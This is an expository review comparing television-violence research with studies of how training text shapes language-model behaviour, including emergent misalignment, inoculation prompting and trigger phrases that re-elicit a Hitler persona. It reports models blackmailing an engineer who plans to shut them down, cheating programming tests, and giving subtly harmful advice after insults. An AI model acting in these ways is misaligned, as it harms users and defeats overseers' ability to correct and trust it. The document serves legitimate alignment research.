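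For the control, Betley's team kept the assistant's insecure answers and changed only the requests. Users now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security course. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment. The team suggested that the assistant's behaviour no longer implied bad intentions, since it was giving a teacher the code they had asked for.

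The design resembles that of the *Champion* experiments. The teaching context stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but it did not stop the models from writing insecure code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave such models ordinary coding tasks and found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without the teaching context.

It had not entirely stopped the spread, either. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and asked the models eight general questions, such as what they thought about gender roles. Almost none of the answers were misaligned. When the researchers added wording about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One answer was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no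 misaligned answers with either wording, so the class wording alone was not responsible.

The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%, so a developer couldn't assume that a result with one model would hold for another. The developer couldn't rely on standard test questions either, because GPT-4.1 passed them.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting turns the teaching context into a general method. The trainer adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Two teams tested the idea at the same time in 2025 and chose the same name for it.

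In their simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues used maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns to do both. When the team added "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and removed it after training, the model mostly answered in English but often still used capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalisation.

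The same team then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, as it did for two other datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music. The models still had the narrow habits from training, including writing insecure code. A similarly worded instruction that didn't describe the fault had no such effect, so adding text to the examples was not enough by itself.

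Wichers and colleagues did reduce the narrow fault, because their instructions asked for that fault directly. In one experiment, they trained a model on cheating solutions to programming problems, which worked only for the single test case shown. Adding an instruction to write that kind of code made the trained model cheat less and solve more problems properly. With two of their four instructions, it solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution it had trained on was a cheat. It had presumably learned something useful from those solutions about writing Python and following instructions.

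They got similar results with rude replies from Reddit and with a model that learned to agree with users' wrong arithmetic answers. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Placement probably explains part of the contrast with Enkhbayar's warnings. An inoculation instruction is in the request, while these experiments train the model to write the answer. Enkhbayar's warnings were in the text that the model learned to write, so it wrote them too. The content also differs, since an inoculation instruction is a request for the bad answer and a warning is advice to avoid it. Testing the same warning in both positions would show how much of the difference comes from placement.

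### How the instruction works

Training changes a model more when the model assigns the correct token a low probability. The push to raise that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability before the update. If a model normally gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, then $1-p$ is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 0.9, then $1-p$ is only 0.1, and the push is about a tenth as large.

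When the instruction tells the model to write in Spanish, training on Spanish text in capital letters does little to change which language it uses by default. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the model doesn't yet predict them well, and training makes it more likely to use them. Once the trainer removes the instruction, the model goes back to English but keeps writing in capitals.

Wichers and colleagues put this into a rough equation. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the original model shows a trait on ordinary prompts, $T_s$ how strongly it shows the trait when an instruction $s$ asks for it, and $T^*$ the level in the training answers. After training with the instruction and then removing it, the level should be about

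$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 10 out of 100 for rudeness, the training replies score 80, and $k$ is 0.9. An instruction that makes the original model score 70 would leave it at $10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19$. A feeble instruction that raises it only to 20 would leave it at 64.

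The equation implies that a trainer should choose the instruction that produces the most unwanted behaviour before training. This worked reasonably well in four tests, where the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it protected against that behaviour ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

It also explains why an instruction can block a trait it doesn't mention. The team trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training kept the model from becoming brief but let it become playful. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from becoming either. Playful answers tend to be warm, so the instruction had already supplied some of the empathy that training would otherwise have taught.

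The best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment in which Tan and colleagues gave an instruction its meaning through training. They first trained a model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers, each beginning with "You are Alice". As Bob, the model still answered in Spanish. But when they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model answer in German as Bob too. The words "You are Alice" therefore protected the model only when it had already learned to associate them with German. A similar test with capital letters worked less well.

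Some results don't fit the equation. None of the instructions made the original programming model cheat, so they shouldn't have protected it, but they did. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that instructions often failed to draw out harmful behaviour from a model before training, possibly because the model refused. The Slocum team's longer disclaimer summarised the false claim in advance, which should have made the rest of the document less surprising, but the model still came to believe the claim. Perhaps the model needs to treat a text as something it was asked to say, as well as being able to predict it.

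### What brings the behaviour back

An instruction used in training can become a trigger for the bad behaviour. The model has seen that behaviour only alongside the instruction, so anything similar to the instruction may bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could produce broadly misaligned answers, even though secure code is the opposite of the original fault.

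Dubiński and colleagues tested this further with a dataset of 90 personal answers, all in an unusual format. Each answer looked harmless, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, but together they matched Adolf Hitler's biography. A model trained on them called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when a question asked for that format. The team then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples. In seven of ten training runs, the model called itself Hitler almost always with the instruction and at most 1% of the time without it.

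The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. The harmless instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the trained models but brought the persona back up to 90% of the time in others. A different training instruction, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. The risk therefore depends heavily on the exact instruction.

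These failures with opposite instructions are the clearest evidence here on negation. A person takes "never do this" and "do this" as opposite orders, but the fine-tuned model sometimes responded to the words they share. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented word that marks bad training material. Prompts containing the word raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions similar to the training material. Negating the prompt often failed to prevent this increase, though the results varied widely between training runs.

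Shared words probably explain only part of the effect. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by their wording, their meaning and the internal state they produced in the model. The internal state best predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back. Prompts that read quite differently from the training instruction could still put the model in nearly the same state. The evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in one family of models.

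Researchers have tried several remedies. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) attached the instruction only to examples that showed the unwanted trait, and paired clean examples with neutral, unrelated or negated instructions. The model could then learn to associate a negated instruction with good behaviour, and a narrower range of prompts triggered the trait. Dubiński's team instead trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written itself, which should be more probable under that model than another model's answers. With the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time, down from 22%, and with similar or opposite instructions it gave none. The approach helped one other model but not a third.

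Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models, according to Dubiński's team. In that training, unlike in most of these experiments, the model reasons before it answers and learns from its own answers. Both features reduced the problem in tests but did not remove it. An inoculated model could still be safer than one trained on the same data without an instruction, if its developer also tests it with prompts that resemble the training material.

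### Why television and code seem to disagree

In the boxing experiments, a good reason for a beating made provoked viewers more aggressive, whereas in the experiments with code, a good reason made models behave better. The two sets of experiments measured different things, so these results don't show that justification affects people and language models in opposite ways.

Experimenters who showed *Champion* counted electric shocks, a rough substitute for the violence on the screen. The nearest equivalent in a model is how often it writes insecure code for someone who hasn't asked for it. The teaching context made little difference to that rate, but it reduced how often the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. To measure the same thing, a television experiment would have to show students a justified or an unjustified beating and then give them a chance to lie, steal or give a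 stranger dangerous advice.

The reasons also differ because a boxer's grievance excuses a beating that still hurts someone, while a teacher's request for a flawed example to use in a security class changes the assistant's act into one that need not harm anybody. A closer match for the boxing film would be a story in which a programmer plants a security hole to take revenge on a cruel employer. If a model trained on that story became more likely to plant security holes than one trained on a story in which the programmer acted out of greed, the result would agree with the television experiments.

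In both literatures, harmful behavior was linked to a resemblance between the current situation and the earlier film or training text. Provoked students were most aggressive after a film about revenge, in which the boxer's situation resembled their own, and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when a question resembled the requests in its training. The causes may be quite different, since the students had a grudge against a real person, while the model's prompt only contained a few words like those in its training.

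## Language models trained on rewritten text and on stories with different characters

Rewriting a harmful passage, instead of attaching a warning to it, can easily change more than the writer intended. A scene invented for illustration shows the problem:

> Ines and Paul shared an office. One evening Ines opened Paul's laptop and deleted the only copy of his report. She locked the door and went home.

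The middle sentence describes the harmful act and stays the same in every version. Each rewrite replaces either the first sentence or the last.

| Feature | Replacement | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | First sentence: "Paul's report framed Ines for theft." | Detail: Paul becomes a villain |
| Reward | Last sentence: "Her boss found out and promoted her." | Detail: somebody discovers the act |
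| Punishment | Last sentence: "Her boss found out and fired her." | Detail: somebody discovers the act |
| Realism | First sentence: "Ines and Paul were talking foxes." | Tone: the scene becomes comic |
| Hero | First sentence: "Ines ran the town's food bank, and everyone there adored her." | Length and tone: five more words, and warmer ones |

The reward and punishment versions differ by a single word, so comparing them with each other is fair. Comparing either with the original is less fair, because nobody in the original finds out what Ines did. The justified version is as long as the original, but it also gives readers a reason to dislike Paul, a problem much like the one Lachlan saw in the boxing experiments. The foxes make the scene funny as well as unreal.

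The hero is the hardest character to write, because one sentence about a food bank hardly makes Ines a heroine. A story that did might run to 500 words. The deletion takes up 14 of the original's 27 words but would be less than 3% of the longer story, so relatively little of a model's training on that story would involve predicting the harmful part.

The position of the change also matters, because the promotion and the firing come only after the deletion. If the model trained on the firing later deleted fewer files than the one trained on the promotion, it would have to have learnt to do so from the last seven words.

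### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) have rewritten harmful text on the largest scale so far, though they were not trying to isolate one feature. In *Safety Pretraining*, they scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They then had a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3, using a dozen styles from podcasts to classroom lectures. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text.

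In one example, the original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, followed by the website's invitation to leave a comment. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism and are a painful part of the country's history. The opening of this conversation leaves out the town, the year and the popularity of such postcards as souvenirs. It also mentions trees, which are not in the caption.

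By the standard of the Ines scene, the rewriting changed almost everything. The instructions required disclaimers before sensitive ideas, explanations of why the material was sensitive, and sentences that would each be safe to read alone. The last requirement makes it nearly impossible to keep a description of a harmful act word for word. The rewriting is similar to heavily editing a television programme and adding a parent's comments.

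Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. After the same kind of safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless school maths problems, which weakened their refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded after this fine-tuning.

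| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% |
| Safe pages only | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

The refusals and the moral education came from the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5. A final version, which also tagged unsafe text and steered the model's output away from the tag, brought the rate down to about 8%.

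The fall from 43.8% to 33.6% is a better measure of the benefit of rewriting than the fall from 38.8% to 33.6%, which Maini and colleagues use. The raw mixture in their comparison also contained the worst pages, so the result includes the effect of leaving those pages out. In the better comparison, the only change was adding the rewritten pages. But it still compares rewritten pages about harmful subjects with no such pages at all.

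The missing model is one trained on the safe pages and the original, unrewritten pages that scored 1 to 3. If $x$ is the rate for that model, the fall of 10.2 points splits into

$$(43.8 - x) + (x - 33.6),$$

where the first part is the effect of covering harmful subjects at all and the second is the effect of rewriting. If $x$ were 36, for example, rewriting would account for only 2.4 of the 10.2 points. The experiment is good evidence that developers can do better than deleting everything unsafe, but weak evidence about rewriting itself.

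The examples of refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, so the results also don't support the team's claim that moral education brought the largest gain. The examples show the model what to do when someone makes a harmful request, so it is unsurprising that they helped in a test made up of such requests.

### Stories in which the AI behaves well

Other researchers have changed what the characters in the training text do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems becomes more likely to behave badly itself. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was invented documents, including news articles, science fiction and film summaries. AI systems facing a high-stakes choice behaved well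 in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The team removed most discussion of AI from a third model's training text.

The models then had to choose between two actions in situations such as designing their own successor. The team had written documents about situations similar to some of these, but not others.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
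|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect and the bad examples a small one, and only the effect of the good examples extended to new situations. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, and with a prompt asking for the same qualities, the model trained on the good examples still made bad choices less often than the one trained on ordinary text (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The model trained on the bad examples ended up slightly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to train away.

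Tice's team did the equivalent of replacing a violent television programme with a peaceful one. Their result shows that the behaviour of characters in training text matters, but it provides little evidence about how to present a harmful act. The one relevant detail is that the good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, giving its reasons. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is why adding these documents worked better than removing text about AI. But the model trained on the filtered text also had hardly any examples of AI systems behaving well, so the good conduct alone could explain the difference.

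The good documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful data. The team tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is easier than acting well in a long task.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic used a harder test in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). A model processes a company's emails, which show that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. The researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave. This training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

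About 12,000 of the stories narrated the character's thoughts and feelings as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The team doesn't know which features of the stories mattered. Any set of stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well.

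A separate experiment by the same team comes closer to separating the effect of an assistant's reasons from the effect of its actions. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant turned down a tempting but unethical way of reaching its goal. This lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers to the same kind of dilemma, instructing the assistant to think carefully about its obligations, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant still turned down the temptation but was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. After training on them, the rate of misconduct was about 3%.

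The assistant made the same choice in both sets, so the explanation probably made most of the difference. But the answers with explanations were new, rather than the old answers with explanations added, so they may have differed in other ways too. Kutasov and colleagues also tested only good behaviour. If a good reason makes a model more likely to copy good behaviour, a persuasive excuse might make it more likely to copy bad behaviour.

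### How easily other training overrides a story

Li and colleagues, in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), found that documents about a model's intended values could influence what it learnt from later, ambiguous examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), tested how robust such effects are. Their models assigned ships to trade routes. Some had been trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed a fair-minded charter, and others on text about dispatchers who maximised profit.

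The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model previously trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure dropped to 13%.

In conversation, this model still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change in its choices. The result fits Bandura's distinction between acquisition and performance well, because the model had learnt what a good dispatcher does and could explain it but still picked the profitable ship.

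Descriptions also worked less well than examples. Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed dispatchers obeying two of the charter's rules with the same amount of text describing those rules. Without examples in the later fine-tuning either, the models gained less from the documents. A story that shows a character acting well may therefore do more than an essay about how characters should act.

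### Sabotage after an insult

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether an AI assistant also picks up habits from human characters. The researchers generated short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In most of them, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly insults the adviser, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

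The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 100 contained sabotage. They then tested it as an ordinary assistant, with another model playing a user who wanted help with topics such as home safety, cooking or money. None of the test situations appeared in the stories. When the user was rude, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, it gave safe advice at first but recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it.

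With polite users, the same model never gave harmful advice. A model trained only on the benign stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users, so the insults alone can't explain the result. Training on more sabotage stories led to more sabotage. The researchers found the same pattern in another model, Kimi-K2.6, although it sometimes abandoned its safe advice after an insult even without training on the sabotage stories. In those cases it seemed to be giving in to the user rather than retaliating.

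These stories resemble the boxing films about revenge, because the adviser harms someone who has just wronged her, and the assistant does the same when a user wrongs it. But every act of sabotage in the stories followed an insult, so the model may only have learned to expect sabotage after an insult. To find out whether the insult works as an excuse, the researchers would need stories in which the adviser harms a polite person, or has a much better reason than hurt pride.

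### Attitudes that only the narrator reveals

The best-controlled experiment in *Story Imprinting* on how a story is told concerns a character's likes and dislikes, not harm. The researchers generated conversations in which one person helps another with a spreadsheet or offers emotional support, then had a model add narration around the dialogue. In some stories, the helper's body language suggested that they liked spreadsheets and disliked emotional support, and in others the reverse. For example, one helper's fingers "paused mid-keystroke" at the mention of a spreadsheet function. The helper never stated a preference and gave good advice either way.

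After training on 4,000 such stories, Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the helpers in the stories seemed to like spreadsheets, 16% if they seemed to dislike them, and 43% if the narration was neutral. The preference also spread to related tasks. Models trained on stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over finding comforting films or books 61% of the time, compared with 36% after neutral narration.

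A novelist can show a character's pleasure or disgust without changing what the character does, and this evidence suggests that a language model can learn the difference. A writer could apply the method to a violent scene by keeping the blow and the dialogue but having the narrator describe the attacker as either thrilled or sickened. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a related effect, in which models trained on reactions in talks with a counsellor came to choose the underlying beliefs in other settings. The models did not become more willing to help with harmful requests, which they refused 94% to 100% of the time.

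### Which characters the assistant copies

*Story Imprinting* then tested whether it matters who has the habit, using models trained on an equal mix of stories about two types of character. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The experiment also included models trained with the habits swapped, in case bees were easier to learn.

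After training on 8,000 stories, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. It also copied helpful characters more than sarcastic ones or ones who secretly gave bad advice. The gap was smallest, about 30% to 20%, when the other character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it.

The researchers attribute this result to the helpful adviser behaving much as an AI assistant does. The result also seems to fit the National Television Violence Study's prediction about attractive perpetrators, since a helpful person is easier to like than a dismissive one, but two of the researchers' comparisons suggest they are right. The person asking for help was as polite as the adviser, yet had less influence. The second comparison is stronger evidence: when the team instructed the trained model to be dismissive, it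 switched to the dismissive character's habit. That character was no more likeable than before, but he now resembled the role the model was playing.

Admiration doesn't always depend on similarity in people either, since a boy may admire a hero precisely because the hero is nothing like him. For a language model, the risk seems to come from a character whose manner resembles the model's own, whether or not readers admire that character.

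The switch also shows that the model had learnt both habits, despite its low score in the first test. Similarly, the children in Bandura's study imitated the punished attacker once they were offered treats. A developer who rewrites a harmful act so that a repellent character commits it may therefore make the assistant less likely to copy the act by default, but users may still be able to elicit it by prompting the model to be repellent.

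In another, much more tightly controlled experiment, the two types of character differed systematically only in the university named on objects such as a sweatshirt or a mug. The researchers left a blank for the name in each story and filled in either an elite university or a less prestigious one. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of the elite characters in 49.6% of conversations and those of the other characters in 21.7%.

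Slocum and colleagues found that the credibility of a source had little effect on whether a model came to believe a false claim, which is evidence against explaining the effect of prestige as admiration or simple deference to authority. The researchers suggest that the model represents its assistant as similar to a graduate of an elite university. The stories mentioned the university five to eight times each, far more than a normal story would, so the effect may be much weaker in ordinary fiction.

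The habits in these comparisons were mostly harmless, and a model's safety training discourages a remark about bees less than it would a violent act. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared harmful material by fine-tuning models either on incorrect advice or on answers to the same kinds of question written in the voice of an evil character. The evil answers made the models much more likely to express malicious intentions in general, while the incorrect advice had almost no such effect.

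This suggests that a model learns more from a malicious adviser than from an incompetent one. But malicious and incompetent advisers give different advice, so the advice changed along with the character. To separate the two effects, Su and colleagues would have had to use the same bad advice in both sets and vary only what the text revealed about the adviser.

### The same answers as examples and as documents

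Harmful text can also affect a model that reads it in a prompt rather than training on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked them unrelated questions. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to earlier questions, with a space for the next answer. In the other, the same answers appeared as extracts from documents for the model to consult.

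Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more misaligned replies when the advice was presented as earlier answers than when it was presented as documents. The difference was 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 points for sports advice. With the documents alone, it gave almost no misaligned replies. When the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the documents containing bad financial advice, the rate rose from zero to 68%. The same instruction with safe documents had no such effect, so the increase depended on both the bad advice and the instruction.

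Labelling the bad answers as negative examples in a prompt kept misalignment at zero, a much better result than warnings achieved in training text. The label might not work as well in training, because a model can use a label in its prompt to decide how to respond, whereas training affects later responses, when the label is no longer present. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no difference between earlier answers and documents, so the difference doesn't hold for all language models, even in prompts.

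Still, Liu and colleagues kept the harmful words the same while changing how they presented them, which few of the training experiments did. Television has no close equivalent to their comparison, because viewers aren't given an empty space in which to act out the next scene, although the playroom with a Bobo doll was perhaps similar.

### Television's features, one by one

A direct test of a television feature would change only that feature in the training text and measure how often the model reproduces the harmful act. No published experiment appears to have done this for any feature. A near test changes something similar to the feature or measures a different outcome.

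| Television feature | Test in training text | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive perpetrator | Near | *Story Imprinting*, on characters who resemble the assistant |
| Justified violence | Near | Insecure code requested for a class; reasons for good conduct in Kutasov and colleagues |
| Realistic violence | Near | Documents labelled as false |
| Rewards | None | – |
| Punishments | None | – |
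| Signs of pain and harm | None | – |
| Graphic violence | None | – |
| Humour | None | – |
| Conventional weapons | None | – |

The comparison between television and training text is loosest for realism. Labelling a document as false resembles telling children that a riot was staged, but the experiments with such labels measured belief, not behaviour. Kutasov's team improved a model's conduct with obviously fictional stories, so a model can learn from text that isn't presented as true. However, the team did not test the same stories presented as fact. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) found that negative narratives made models' moral decisions worse in both extreme and realistic settings, but stories in such different settings differ in much besides realism.

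The rewrites in *Safety Pretraining* don't test the effect of showing the victim's pain. They often explain why something is harmful, but the explanations come with disclaimers and the rewriting removes much of the original material.

No study tests whether it matters if characters in the training text are rewarded or punished. This is the most striking gap, since these features have the strongest support in the research on people. Research on reward in language models is usually about rewarding the model itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, is about reinforcement learning in which a model's own misbehaviour earns a higher score. That is closer to giving video game players points for running over pedestrians than to showing them a driver who gets away with it. The paper's filter for training documents also rejected any in which ChatGPT broke its rules, even if the writer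 condemned it, so the corpus could not show whether condemnation helps.

The experiment would not be hard to run. The blank that held a university's name in *Story Imprinting* could hold the word "promoted" or "fired" in thousands of stories like the one about Ines. Suppose that 16% of test conversations led to harm after the promotions and 8% after the firings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, researchers need roughly

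$$n \approx \frac{8\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations with each version, or about 260 in this case. The *Story Imprinting* team ran 720 with each of its sabotage models. The researchers would also have to train several copies on each set of stories, because conversations with a single copy cannot show how much the result varies from one training run to the next.
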